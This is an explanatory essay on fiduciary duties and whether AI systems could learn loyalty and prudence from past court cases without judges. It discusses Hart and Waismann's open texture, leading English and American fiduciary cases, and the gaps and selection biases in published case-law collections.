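# Fiduciary standards without courts: learning them from past cases, deciding new disputes, and keeping their meaning from drifting

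## Fiduciary duties and why their wording settles so little

A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and has a legal duty to use it for that person, the beneficiary. Examples include a trustee who looks after an inheritance until a child grows up, a company director running a business with shareholders' money, a lawyer acting for a client, and an investment adviser deciding what to buy with a customer's savings. The word comes from *fiducia*, Latin for trust, and Benthall and Shekman, in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), trace the idea to Hammurabi's Code. They give two usual reasons for imposing fiduciary duties. People who hand their money or their health to an expert are exposed to that expert and can't easily check the work. And no contract can list everything the expert ought to do in every situation, so the law covers the rest with broad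 duties.

Three of those duties appear in most of fiduciary law. An uncle who holds a house and some savings in trust for his niece owes her all three. The duty of loyalty requires him to act for her and to avoid unauthorised profits and conflicts of interest, so he may not quietly buy the house from the trust, even at a price he thinks fair. The duty of prudence, which company lawyers call the duty of care, requires him to manage her affairs with the care and skill of a sensible manager, so he may not put all the savings into a friend's restaurant. The duty to account requires him to keep records and show her what he did with the property, so he must keep the bank statements and let her see them.

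Fiduciary duties differ by occupation. In Benthall and Shekman's list, loyalty forbids a director to take a business opportunity that belongs to the company, and care requires her to monitor the company's activities. An investment adviser must keep books and records, and a lawyer must avoid conflicts of interest and stay in touch with the client. Nobody could derive these details from the words "loyalty" and "care" alone. Courts worked out many of them over a long time, often by judging people who had failed to meet them.

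### Rules and standards

Loyalty and prudence are standards. A standard, such as "drive reasonably" or "act prudently", gets most of its content when somebody applies it to the facts, whereas a rule, such as a speed limit, has most of its content before anyone acts. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two. Legislators can work out in advance how a good driver behaves on a given road, which makes the law more expensive to write, or they can leave that work and its cost to every driver deciding how fast to go and every judge who looks at a crash afterwards.

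Suppose a rule takes *D* more effort to write than a standard and saves *s* effort each time someone applies it. The rule takes less effort overall once people have applied it more than *D*/*s* times. Thousands of drivers pass the same speed sign every day, so the speed limit soon makes up for the extra effort of writing it. A trustee wondering whether to sell the family farm to a cousin in a drought year faces a question that may never come up again in that form, so it would be odd for anyone to have drafted a rule for it.

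How easily a law can be applied also affects behaviour. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to comply with a rule than with a standard, because they can find out beforehand what the rule requires. He also distinguished when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, and returned to this distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). The distinction matters for fiduciary law, which is full of detail that comes from past decisions rather than the wording of the duties.

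### Open texture

Rules also leave gaps. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each wrote code to enforce ordinary speed limits. Their programs issued noticeably different numbers and types of tickets when run on the same driving data.

In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann named a deeper version of this problem "open texture." *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a term *P* as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of *P* nor any fact about the world determines whether *P* applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat next door that later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody who used the word ever had to decide.

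Open texture differs from both vagueness and ambiguity. A vague word such as "tall" has a boundary that everyone can see is unclear, and people can agree to make it precise. Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall from 1.835 metres up. An ambiguous word such as "bank" has two separate meanings, and the speaker can be asked which one she meant. Neither remedy works for open texture, since nobody knows beforehand where the gap will appear. Philosophers dispute exactly how open texture and vagueness are related. Waismann thought of open texture as the possibility of vagueness, but Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, rejects both that view and Waismann's account of vagueness. Despite this dispute, the practical point for a lawyer is that better drafting can remove some of the uncertainty but not all of it.

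Shapiro and Roberts add that open texture often becomes visible when something people took for granted stops being true. In an example they borrow from Simon Blackburn, the word "mother" caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, but then reproductive medicine separated the two roles. Fiduciary law also rests on many assumptions, including that a fiduciary is one person with one set of financial interests. Suppose two copies of the same AI model advise the buyer and the seller of a house. A lawyer who acted for both sides would have an obvious conflict of interest, but the phrase "conflict of interest" doesn't settle whether the copies have one.

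The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into law. His example, from the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* in *The Concept of Law* (Hart, 1961), is a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car counts as one. Hart traced the difficulty to two human handicaps. The first is ignorance of fact, since lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances. The second is indeterminacy of aim. The people who wrote the park rule had decided that quiet mattered more than motor traffic, but not whether it mattered more than children's games with toy cars, because that question had not occurred to them. When it does come up, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

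In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert (2020) argues that Waismann's bizarre cases differ from Hart's ordinary ones only in degree. Fiduciary law has to deal with both kinds. The case of the two AI advisers is close to Waismann's cat, while most disputes look more like Hart's toy car.

Hart thought general standards settle some cases at the extremes. A trustee who drains the account to pay his gambling debts, for example, has plainly breached his duty. Between the extremes, a person must comply with what Hart called a variable standard before any official has defined it, and may learn what it required only afterwards, from a court.

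### What "punctilio" told Walter Salmon

In 1902 Walter Salmon took a twenty-year lease on the Hotel Bristol, at Forty-second Street and Fifth Avenue in New York, to turn it into shops and offices. Morton Meinhard, a woolen merchant, put up half the money in return for 40% of the net profits for five years and 50% after that. They shared any losses equally, and Salmon alone managed the building. In January 1922, with less than four months of the lease to run, the owner of the site offered Salmon a new lease on the Bristol and the neighbouring lots, renewable for up to eighty years, that provided for a $3 million building. Salmon took it through a company he controlled and didn't tell Meinhard. Meinhard found out in February, demanded a share, and sued.

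Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote probably the best-known sentence in American fiduciary law in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928). Writing for the Court of Appeals of New York, he held partners in a joint venture to "Not honesty alone, but the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". *The Story of Meinhard v. Salmon*, a later history of the dispute, describes the case as still defining how lawyers think about fiduciary duty eight decades later. The law professor Lawrence Mitchell, in an excerpt in Delaware Litigation's *Meinhard v. Salmon a Seminal Opinion Analyzed* (2007), explains a punctilio as a fine point of exactness in conduct or ceremony, with roots in Renaissance Italy and ideas of chivalry.

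Cardozo's sentence about honor does not settle whether Salmon, who managed the property, had to tell Meinhard about the offer, give him half of it, or turn it down. Cardozo's answer was narrower than his language. He said Salmon should at least have disclosed the offer so that Meinhard could compete for it. He expressly declined to say whether Salmon could have disclosed it, won the lease and kept it all for himself. If the offer had concerned a building far away, Salmon might have kept it, "or so we shall assume".

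Earlier cases did not dictate the result either. Cardozo noted that counsel had cited none "precisely similar". Many precedents barred a partner from secretly renewing the firm's lease for himself, but this new lease included extra land and a new building, so it was not strictly a renewal. Two older opinions contained conflicting remarks on whether a partner could buy the landlord's interest outright. All the judges agreed that Salmon and Meinhard owed each other duties like those of partners, but Judge Andrews still dissented. He distinguished relationships such as trustee and beneficiary, where courts sometimes apply the principle rigidly, from looser ones where the law requires fair dealing and honesty and "nothing more".

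Even the judges and officials who found for Meinhard disagreed about what he should get. A referee gave him 25% of the lease, and the Appellate Division raised that to half. The Court of Appeals let Salmon hand over shares in his company instead, with one extra share for himself so that he kept control. Cardozo thought it very likely that Salmon had acted "in all good faith". Salmon got the standard wrong without meaning any fraud, and he waited almost seven years for a final answer.

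### Fiduciary duties for AI

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Developers train it further on ratings from people or other models to make its answers more useful. It can also act for a user if it is connected to a browser or a brokerage account. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, note that the training text already includes extensive case law, legislation and other legal writing.

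Writers turn to fiduciary law because it is hard to tell an AI system what to do. Nay illustrates this with an imaginary AI adviser whose client wants as much wealth as possible at retirement. The adviser takes enormous risks, since a gamble can have the highest expected payoff. Its designers then change the goal to maximizing the chance of a comfortable minimum, and the client retires rich on paper, with assets she can't sell without wrecking their price. The third version is also told to serve as her fiduciary, and Nay hopes this instruction will convey what courts have decided about many earlier advisers. Kolt and colleagues add the political argument that companies now write most of the principles their AI systems follow, whereas law, at least in a working democracy, comes from public institutions that people can watch and influence.

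The proposals differ on who owes the duty. In Nay's story the system itself acts as the client's fiduciary. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues want systems such as Siri and Alexa to be loyal to their users and free of conflicts of interest built in by the manufacturer. Benthall and Shekman also set requirements for the system, but their "Fiduciary AI" upholds duties that its *operator* owes, so a person or company remains legally responsible. Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duties on the developer, who controls an assistant's behaviour and memory and can revise both at will. Lange lists four duties (loyalty, care, good faith and candour) and argues that a developer can breach them without harming anyone. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) places responsibility on the company that deploys the system, even where the user came to trust the system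 because of how it presented itself.

These differences affect how much each proposal depends on courts. If a developer owes the duty, the developer can be sued, and Marks relies on judges to identify the new fiduciary relationships case by case. But if an AI system is supposed to carry out the duty itself, the duty's meaning has to be available whenever the system acts, perhaps thousands of times a day, without a judge there to interpret it.

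### Nay's claim

Nay answers this by reversing Kaplow's cost comparison. He argues that, for an AI system, most of the effort a standard requires goes into training. Applying the standard afterwards takes little effort, because what the system has learned extends to situations nobody listed. He concludes that "standards learned by AI do not require adjudication for resolution of meaning". The system learns them from past legal applications before it acts, and can update them with further training on the latest data.

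*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) uses court opinions as data, breaking each one into a situation, an action and the court's verdict on the action. In one example, a bank that runs a retirement plan for its employees adds six of its own expensive, poorly performing funds to the plan's investment options, and this action is labeled "negative". Nay tested language models on labels of this general kind, with some success.

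Learning a standard from past cases has a good deal in its favor. Hart compared precedent to a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch. The boy has to guess which details matter, such as which hand removes the hat or whether the hat goes under the seat. He mostly guesses right because he already knows what sort of thing adults care about. A model trained on a vast range of human writing has similar background knowledge, which it could not get from a list of verdicts alone.

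Nay's account has more trouble with the toy car in the park. He separates uncertainty that more data can reduce, such as what citizens prefer, from plain randomness, such as a defendant's middle name. The toy car fits neither category, because nobody has yet formed an aim on the question. More opinions might help a model predict what a judge would choose, but the record would still not contain that choice.

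Nay's own texts also rely on courts. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* leaves every ultimate legal question to a human court opinion, and treats this as an advantage because people could then check systems more intelligent than themselves. The two positions are compatible as long as courts keep operating, because the system can act on what it has learned while judges correct it and supply new material. Without courts, the claim becomes much stronger, because the existing record and whatever updating is still possible would have to replace everything courts do for a standard.

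Courts do three jobs for a standard. They give it content. After *Meinhard*, a managing partner knows that he may not secretly take over an extension of the venture's lease. They also decide new cases, including those no precedent fits, and the losing party must then comply, for instance by handing over shares. Benthall and Shekman describe a school of legal economists who see this as the point of fiduciary law, with the court completing a contract that the parties could not finish themselves. Finally, courts revise the standard. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), a Massachusetts court set a test of prudence that Benthall and Shekman summarise as favouring regular income over speculation. Today's prudent investor rule follows modern portfolio theory, which judges an investment by its place in the whole portfolio. State legislatures and a body of legal experts had a large part in that change,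 alongside the courts, and all of them had recognised authority. Someone would also have to produce the "latest data" that Nay refers to.

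## How courts gave the duty of loyalty its content

Courts explain what loyalty requires only when somebody brings them a complaint. Suppose the uncle who holds a house in trust for his niece sells it to a company he secretly owns. Several things have to happen before other trustees can learn anything from the sale.

### From a complaint to a precedent

The niece first has to find out about the conflict of interest. The duty to account helps her, because the uncle's records show the buyer's name, and she can look up who owns the buyer. Without that duty, only the uncle would know about the conflict, and he has a reason to hide it.

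Trust disputes once began with the trustee's records. The Court of Chancery, the English court that developed trust law, would order an official called a master to go through the trustee's accounts. If the master found an unauthorised payment, the beneficiary could strike it out, and the trustee then had to replace the money. Or she could adopt the payment as if the trustee had made it for her, and take whatever it had earned. Lord Leggatt describes this procedure in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). Lawyers still say that a fiduciary must "account for" a profit when they mean that he must both disclose it and hand it over.

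The niece also needs standing, the legal right to bring the claim. A neighbour who notices the sale doesn't have it. Standing causes more trouble in companies, because directors normally decide whether a company sues, and they are unlikely to sue themselves. In 1935 four directors of Regal, a cinema company, made a private profit on shares in its subsidiary. Regal sued them only after new owners had bought it, as Nolan (2012) recounts in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver (1942)*. It probably wouldn't have sued if the directors had kept control.

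Next, a judge has to find the facts from documents and witnesses, or the court would have to accept the fiduciary's version of events. Judges have long doubted how well they can do this. In 1802 Lord Eldon set aside a solicitor's purchase from a bankrupt's estate, and said that in most such cases no court could establish the truth. He therefore wanted to forbid these purchases however honest they looked. Fiduciary law is strict partly because of this doubt, since a judge who applies a flat ban doesn't have to work out what the fiduciary was thinking.

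The judge applies the standard after the event, so nobody needs to have foreseen a sale to a secretly owned company. If the law were only rules written in advance, the uncle could look for a transaction that nobody had thought to forbid. The judge must also give reasons. If other trustees learned only that the uncle lost, they wouldn't know whether the price was too low, whether he should have revealed that he owned the company, or whether he could never have bought the house.

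The court then orders a remedy, such as cancelling the sale or making the uncle hand over his profit. The defendants in *Rukhadze* argued that the embarrassment of losing in public would deter fiduciaries well enough. Lord Briggs doubted it, and asked who would pay for an expensive lawsuit with so little prospect of getting money back. Without remedies, courts would also see fewer complaints.

Finally, other courts have to follow the decision or at least take account of it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, treated its own past decisions as binding until July 1966. It then announced that it would depart from one "when it appears right to do so", while keeping in mind the people who had arranged their affairs around the old law. If judgments had no force beyond the parties, the next beneficiary would have to pay to argue the same point again. Private settlements and arbitrations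 have this limitation, since other fiduciaries usually never learn the outcome.

### A profit that cost the beneficiary nothing

In the leading English cases, courts have held for three centuries that a trustee may not keep a profit that the beneficiary could never have had. An instruction to be loyal doesn't settle this by itself, and a trustee might well think he may keep the profit, since nobody seems worse off.

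In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. He asked the landlord to renew it for the child, and the landlord refused. A lease of profits gave the landlord no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, so he would have depended on the tenant's promise to pay, and a child couldn't make a binding one. The trustee then took the new lease for himself. His side accepted that a trustee who renews a lease normally holds it for the beneficiary, but argued that the landlord's proven refusal made this case different.

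Lord Chancellor King ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and pay over the profits he had made since the renewal. King did not accuse the trustee of fraud, and he admitted that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind" who could not have the lease. But he thought few beneficiaries would ever get a renewal if trustees could take leases after a refusal. He called the danger "very obvious" and didn't explain it further. In 2025, Lord Leggatt explained that a trustee who stood to gain from a refusal might arrange one, or might not try very hard to avoid it. After *Keech*, loyalty could require a trustee to give up an opportunity even when the beneficiary couldn't take it.

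More than two hundred years later, the House of Lords in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942) applied the same principle to company directors. Regal owned a cinema in Hastings and wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The landlord insisted that the directors guarantee the rent or that the subsidiary have £5,000 of paid-up capital. The directors didn't want to give guarantees and concluded that Regal could afford only £2,000. So in October 1935 four of them each bought 500 shares in the subsidiary at £1 a share. The chairman, Gulliver, found outsiders to take another 500, and the board invited its solicitor, Garton, to buy the last 500. Three weeks later they sold the business to another cinema company, and each block of 500 shares made a profit of about £1,402.

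The trial judge and the Court of Appeal let the directors keep the money because nobody had proved bad faith. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, thought that once the directors had honestly decided that Regal could not invest more, they were free to invest for themselves. The House of Lords disagreed. Viscount Sankey held that the four directors had used knowledge they had only through that role, and had not asked the company's permission. He thought it made no difference that Regal couldn't have paid for the shares, or that the deal would have collapsed without their money. Lord Russell said it was also irrelevant whether they were honest or had benefited the company.

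But two of the defendants won. Gulliver had made no profit himself, and Garton could keep his profit because he had bought his shares with Regal's knowledge and consent. Directors could learn from the case that they needed the company's consent to keep such a profit, even if they had acted in good faith.

*Boardman v Phipps*, reported in 1967, was harder because the beneficiaries had profited from what Boardman did. He was a solicitor advising a family trust that owned a minority of the shares in a textile company. While acting for the trustees, he learned that the company was badly managed and that its assets were worth far more than its share price suggested. The trust had neither the money nor the legal power to buy more shares, and one trustee said he wouldn't consider it under any circumstances. Boardman and one of the beneficiaries bought almost all the other shares, took control, sold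 parts of the business, and made a large return for themselves and the trust. Another beneficiary then sued them.

The House of Lords ruled for him by three votes to two. The majority held that Boardman and his partner had exploited information and an opportunity obtained by acting for the trust, and that only the trustees' informed consent could have excused them. The trial judge had granted the two men a "liberal" allowance for their work and skill, and the higher courts upheld it. Lord Upjohn, dissenting, saw no "real sensible possibility" that Boardman's interests would conflict with his duty. Later courts nevertheless adopted that phrase as their test for conflicts of interest.

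According to Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, *Boardman* settled that a fiduciary cannot keep a profit by showing that he acted in good faith, that the beneficiary lost nothing or even gained, or that he earned the profit with his own money and work. Wilde also quotes another scholar's complaint that the judges never made clear whether the two men were liable because of the conflict of interest, the profit itself, or both. This makes it harder to predict the outcome when a fiduciary makes a profit without any conflict.

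The defendants in *Rukhadze* were less sympathetic. Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a very rich Georgian businessman, died in February 2008 and left assets hidden around the world. A company called SCPI began tracing them for his family while it negotiated a contract for the work. Three men who worked for SCPI and a related partnership planned to take the business for themselves. They disparaged the man behind SCPI to the family, left in May 2011, and signed their own contract with the family in October 2012.

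The trial judge, Mrs Justice Cockerill, put their net profit at $179 million. She let them keep a quarter of it for their work, skill and risk, and ordered them to pay the rest, about $134 million. She did not decide whether SCPI would otherwise have won the contract, so the claimants recovered this sum without proving a loss.

The three men asked the Supreme Court to adopt a "but for" test, under which a fiduciary hands over only the profits he would not have made without his breach. They argued that they could have resigned before doing anything disloyal and still won the same contract. Accepting this would have meant departing from *Regal* and *Boardman*, so seven judges heard the case, and in March 2025 they unanimously refused to adopt the test.

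Lord Briggs, with whom three others agreed, held that a profit made out of a fiduciary position belongs to the beneficiary as soon as the fiduciary receives it, so it doesn't matter what the fiduciary might have earned by behaving better. He also had practical reasons. Most of the evidence about what would have happened is in the fiduciary's hands, and a fiduciary who might keep the money has less reason to avoid conflicts of interest. Anyone who wants to pursue such a business can ask for consent, or can leave and wait until its success no longer depends on anything he learned in the job. Lord Briggs thought judges could use an allowance to soften the result where it is too harsh.

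Briggs illustrated the limits of the rule with horse racing. A director of a car manufacturer may keep what he wins betting on horses after work, but a director of a racing stable needs the company's consent to keep winnings from bets based on what he learned there. For cases in between, Briggs asked whether the profit owed its existence "to a significant extent" to some advantage of the fiduciary position, or to something the fiduciary should have avoided altogether. He declined to offer a more precise test because the facts of this appeal did not suit one.

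Wilde finds this very vague, and suspects that some future defendants will escape liability through what is really a but-for argument. He points to Briggs's discussion of a Singapore case about three brothers who were executors of an estate and also paid directors of companies in which the estate held a few shares. They voted those shares for their own reappointment. The court held that the breach had to have caused the profit, and let them keep their pay. Briggs agreed with the outcome but thought it followed from what had actually happened, because the majority shareholders had also voted for the brothers. This seems little different from saying that they would have been reappointed anyway.

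The other three judges reached the same result for different reasons. Lord Leggatt thought that a fiduciary did wrong by using the beneficiary's property, information or opportunities, and that making a profit was not wrong in itself. He found no reason in *Regal* or *Boardman* why it shouldn't matter that a fiduciary was honest, had enriched the beneficiary, and could do so only by investing his own money. The majority in *Boardman* had relied on *Regal*, which the House of Lords could not yet overrule when it heard the arguments in *Boardman*. In *Regal*, Lord Russell had relied on *Keech*, where the trustee had done nothing to enrich the child. Lord Leggatt said that a request from an honest fiduciary of this kind to reconsider the rule would deserve serious thought.

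According to the court's official summary, Lord Burrows thought the earlier decisions were justified in principle and policy, and in any case not plainly wrong. Lady Rose left any reform to Parliament, which had codified directors' duties as recently as 2006. The law is now clear for disloyal fiduciaries, but a little less secure for someone like Boardman.

Because an unauthorised profit belongs to the beneficiary as soon as it is made, the beneficiary can lose it afterwards. In *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd* (2025), a Mr Ruhan had made an unauthorised profit of about £102 million that his beneficiary could not have made and that had cost it nothing. Mr Stevens then dishonestly helped him dissipate the money. In July 2025 the Supreme Court restored an order against Stevens, with Lord Burrows dissenting, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court clarifies remedies available against dishonest assistant*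 reports.

### Who counts as a fiduciary

These cases concerned what fiduciaries owe. Courts also have to decide who is a fiduciary, and much can depend on the answer, as in the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Limited* (2025). The case combined three disputes about second-hand cars bought on credit. In each, the dealer introduced the customer to a lender, the customer signed a hire-purchase agreement, and the lender paid the dealer a commission that the customer knew little or nothing about.

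On 1 August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that car dealers owed their customers no fiduciary duty when arranging finance, as RPC's *The Supreme Court puts the brakes on motor finance claims* (2025) explains. This was so even though a customer who asks a dealer to find a loan may assume that the dealer is looking for a good one. The Court of Appeal had sided with the customers over the undisclosed commissions. Because the dealers owed no fiduciary duty, the lenders were not liable as accessories to a breach. The customers' bribery claims also failed.

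The decision depended on what the dealers had undertaken to do. In a definition that Lord Briggs quotes in *Rukhadze*, a fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another person in a relationship of trust and confidence. A car dealer openly sells cars for his own profit, and these dealers had never promised to set that interest aside when arranging the loan. The customers' trust in them was not enough to create the duty. This could be a problem for Marks's proposal that judges recognise fiduciary duties where an AI system's manner has led users to trust it, because a court, at least in England, would probably also ask what the company had undertaken to do for those users.

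Many people besides the parties were waiting for the judgment. The court released it at 4.35 on a Friday afternoon, after the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, asked for a time outside market hours (Hartshorn and Cooper, 2025, *Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commission Payments in Car Finance Cases*). Three Stone, a barristers' chambers, writes that the court overturned what lawyers and judges had taken to be the law. The customers still had some protection without a fiduciary duty. One of them, Marcus Johnson, won under consumer credit legislation because his relationship with the lender was unfair, and the regulator announced plans for a wider compensation scheme.

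### Saints, sinners and a table of outcomes

*Hopcraft* and *Rukhadze* influence other people partly through their holdings, the points of law that later courts must respect. In *Saints and Sinners* (1997), the American law professor Edward Rock argued that judges in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, also teach through the stories they tell. In their opinions on fiduciary duty, they describe at length how directors and their advisers behaved, and openly praise or blame them. Rock compared these opinions to sermons. The judge often imposes no penalty, but together the stories show directors how a good director acts. Lawyers pass the lessons on when they advise boards.

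Rock studied management buyouts, in which a company's managers buy it from its shareholders. The managers want a low price but owe the shareholders loyalty, so boards usually appoint a committee of independent directors to bargain with them. In 1988 Chancellor William Allen of Delaware declined to block a buyout of Fort Howard, a paper company, but criticised how its chief executive, one of the buyers, had in effect picked both the committee and its lawyer. A list of results would show only that the defendants won, whereas a lawyer who read the opinion would tell the next committee to choose its own counsel.

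The English cases can be put to the same test. In Nay's format, they would look something like this:

| Case | Situation | Action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keech* | A landlord won't renew a child's lease | The trustee takes the lease himself | Negative |
| *Regal* | A company can't afford all the shares in its subsidiary | Four directors buy some of them | Negative |
| *Boardman* | A trust can't buy more shares in a company | Its solicitor and a beneficiary buy them | Negative |
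| *Rukhadze* | A firm is negotiating a contract | Three of its people leave and take it | Negative |

The table correctly shows that fiduciaries who take opportunities for themselves tend to lose, but it shows much less about what they should have done. Garton bought the same shares as the four directors in *Regal*, on the same day and at the same price, and kept his profit because the board had agreed. Boardman, who acted openly and made money for the trust, was liable, as were three men who had schemed against their own firm. The verdicts alone don't show that Lord Leggatt might treat a future defendant like Boardman differently.

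Even with added columns for consent, honesty and benefit to the beneficiary, the table would include only the facts its compiler expected to matter. Detailed accounts of cases also preserve facts that may turn out to matter later. A careful clerk compiling the table in 1942 might have left out the directors' honesty, because Lord Russell had just declared it irrelevant. In 2025 Lord Leggatt thought it might be relevant after all, and he could say so only because the older judgments had recorded it.

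They can also mislead, because the judge chooses what to include. Many readers know *Regal* as a story about honest directors who rescued a deal and suffered for it. Nolan read the trial papers and the lower courts' unreported judgments, and formed a much less favourable view of the directors. The subsidiary had paid nothing up front for its two leases, yet the sale price a few days later valued them at £15,000. Nolan argues that the leases could have gained so much value only by becoming part of a larger business that included Regal's own cinema. The directors had controlled both companies and decided who got the shares. He thinks the facts plainly showed a conflict of interest, but Regal's lawyers never argued the case on that basis.

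## What court reports record and what they leave out

Nolan came to doubt the directors in *Regal* after he read the trial papers. An AI system that learned loyalty from published judgments would rarely have such papers to check. It would also learn only from disputes that somebody noticed, sued over and pursued until a judge wrote an opinion, and these are a poor sample of how fiduciaries behave.

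### What the collections contain

Between 2013 and 2018 the Harvard Law School Library scanned more than 40 million pages of American court decisions. According to Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project*, this produced over 6.7 million cases covering 360 years. CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, added the Harvard cases in 2024 and is now larger than the Harvard collection, with over 10 million opinions according to Free Law Project's *CourtListener* page. Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources* puts the database's coverage at more than 99% of the precedential case law published in the United States.

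The collection is still growing. By April 2026, Free Law Project staff had scanned over 200,000 pages from books published after Harvard's scans end, and they hoped to reach 2.5 million by the autumn (Palin, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, 2026). Since August, AI agents on Google Cloud's legal platform have been able to search CourtListener directly (Free Law Project, *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*, 2026).

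But because they cover only "published" and "precedential" cases, Harvard's scans leave out most lower-court decisions, along with the parties' filings, court orders and exhibits, according to the Caselaw Access Project's *What data do we have?*

Some appeal court decisions are missing too. McAlister (2021), in *Missing Decisions*, compared the US federal appeal courts' own count of about 34,000 decisions in one year with what lawyers could find on Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law, the main commercial databases. About 27% were missing from the databases. One was the decision in the appeal of Antonio Jones, a prisoner who said an officer had pepper-sprayed him repeatedly while he sat in full restraints. Jones won, and McAlister thinks the decision arguably made new law in that court's region.

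Decisions are probably missing from the databases because these mostly collect what courts post free of charge, and a court that calls its decision a "judgment" instead of an "opinion" may leave it behind a paywall. The missing decisions seem to disproportionately involve people without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens. CourtListener's separate archive of federal court filings may hold some of them, but most trust disputes go to state courts.

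### Which disputes reach a judge

Many disputes end before a judge decides them. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein proposed a model of which disputes go to trial, based on what each side expects to happen there.

Suppose the niece sues her uncle for £1 million over the sale of the house. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that she will win, *d* his estimate of that same chance, *J* the sum at stake, and *C* the amount by which a trial would cost the two of them more than a settlement. They go to trial if

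(*p* − *d*) × *J* > *C*

With *J* at £1 million and *C* at £200,000, their estimates must differ by more than 0.20.

Suppose she puts her chance of winning at 70%, he puts it at 40%, and each would pay half the extra cost of a trial. She expects £600,000 from a trial after her costs, and he expects to lose £500,000 including his. He won't offer as much as she would accept, so they go to trial. Suppose instead that he secretly sold the house to himself at half its value, she has the documents, and both put her chance at 95%. She would take anything above £850,000, and he would pay anything up to £1,050,000. They settle, so no court writes an opinion on his flagrant self-dealing.

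Priest and Klein also explained why people disagree more about some cases than others. They imagined disputes ordered along a line by how badly the defendant behaved, with the legal standard as a point on it. Both sides know where the standard is, but each makes a random error about where their own case lies. Klerman and Lee work through the numbers in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a 2025 review of the model. A plaintiff who places her case exactly on the standard puts her chance of winning at 50%. A defendant who places it one standard deviation to the innocent side puts her chance at 16%. With that gap of 34 points, the niece and her uncle would go to trial. If both place the case two standard deviations further to the innocent side, their estimates fall to 2.2% and 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but hardly at all about who will win. They would also nearly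 agree about who will win if the breach were plain.

Reported trials should therefore cluster near the boundary of a duty. *Boardman*, which the House of Lords decided by three votes to two, fits this well. *Rukhadze* shows that flagrant breaches can still reach a court if the parties disagree about the remedy.

Later work has largely rejected Priest and Klein's inference that plaintiffs' win rates reveal nothing about how strict a legal duty is. They based it on what happens as parties become very good at predicting results. Only the closest cases then go to trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them however strict the law is.

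*The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman 2016) gave the first formal proofs, including that plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties' errors approach zero. Real litigants make much larger errors. Priest and Klein also took a trial rate of 1% to mean that 99% of American cases settle, but judges decide many untried cases on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds, and say it is often 20% or lower elsewhere. They also cite a test by Siegelman and Donohue, who expected dismissed workers to bring weaker employment discrimination claims in recessions, when new jobs are harder to find. Plaintiffs did win less often in recessions, so win rates carry some information about the strength of claims.

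Another criticism matters more for fiduciary law, because a trustee usually knows far more than the beneficiary about what happened. Suppose the niece can't tell how badly her uncle behaved and makes him a single offer to settle. He will probably accept if he knows he is guilty, but he may prefer a trial if his records are clean. Innocent trustees are therefore overrepresented at trial, and beneficiaries win less often than they would if every dispute were tried.

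Klerman and Lee describe several attempts to measure such effects. In one, experts reviewed the files of American medical malpractice claims to judge whether a doctor had made an error. About 10% of the claims involving errors went to trial, compared with 23% of those without errors. In thirteenth-century England, the bias was in the opposite direction. For a time, judges sent private prosecutions to a jury even after the parties had settled, and juries found 82% of the defendants who had not settled guilty, compared with 37% of those who had. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found little or no difference in value between settled and tried cases. Scholars now widely accept that litigated cases aren't a random sample, but because the bias can go in either direction, developers have no standard correction to apply to a case-law corpus.

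### Breaches nobody hears about

Priest and Klein's model starts with two people who know they have a dispute, so it leaves out beneficiaries who never discover a breach. Fiduciaries who are best at hiding their conflicts of interest are therefore the least likely to appear in law reports.

Court reports leave out confidential settlements and private arbitrations, and American stockbrokers' customers often have to take their complaints to an arbitrator. In open court, a judge may give a ruling orally at the end of a hearing, so the reasons are recorded only in a transcript. If a system finds no case about a practice, that doesn't show the practice is rare or allowed.

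The cases that people do file are concentrated in a few kinds of dispute. Thompson and Thomas (2004), in *The New Look of Shareholder Litigation*, studied all the complaints filed in 1999 and 2000 in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the leading American trial court for company law. Of 1,716 complaints at its main branch, 1,003 alleged a breach of fiduciary duty. About 80% of the fiduciary claims were class actions on behalf of a public company's shareholders, challenging what directors had done in an acquisition. About 14% were derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues in the company's name, although law school casebooks concentrate on these.

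Law firms often filed nearly identical complaints about the same deal. With each group of complaints counted once, there were 348 suits, and about 61% of them were acquisition class actions against public companies. Acquisitions accounted for roughly half of the court's fiduciary suits between 2004 and 2019.

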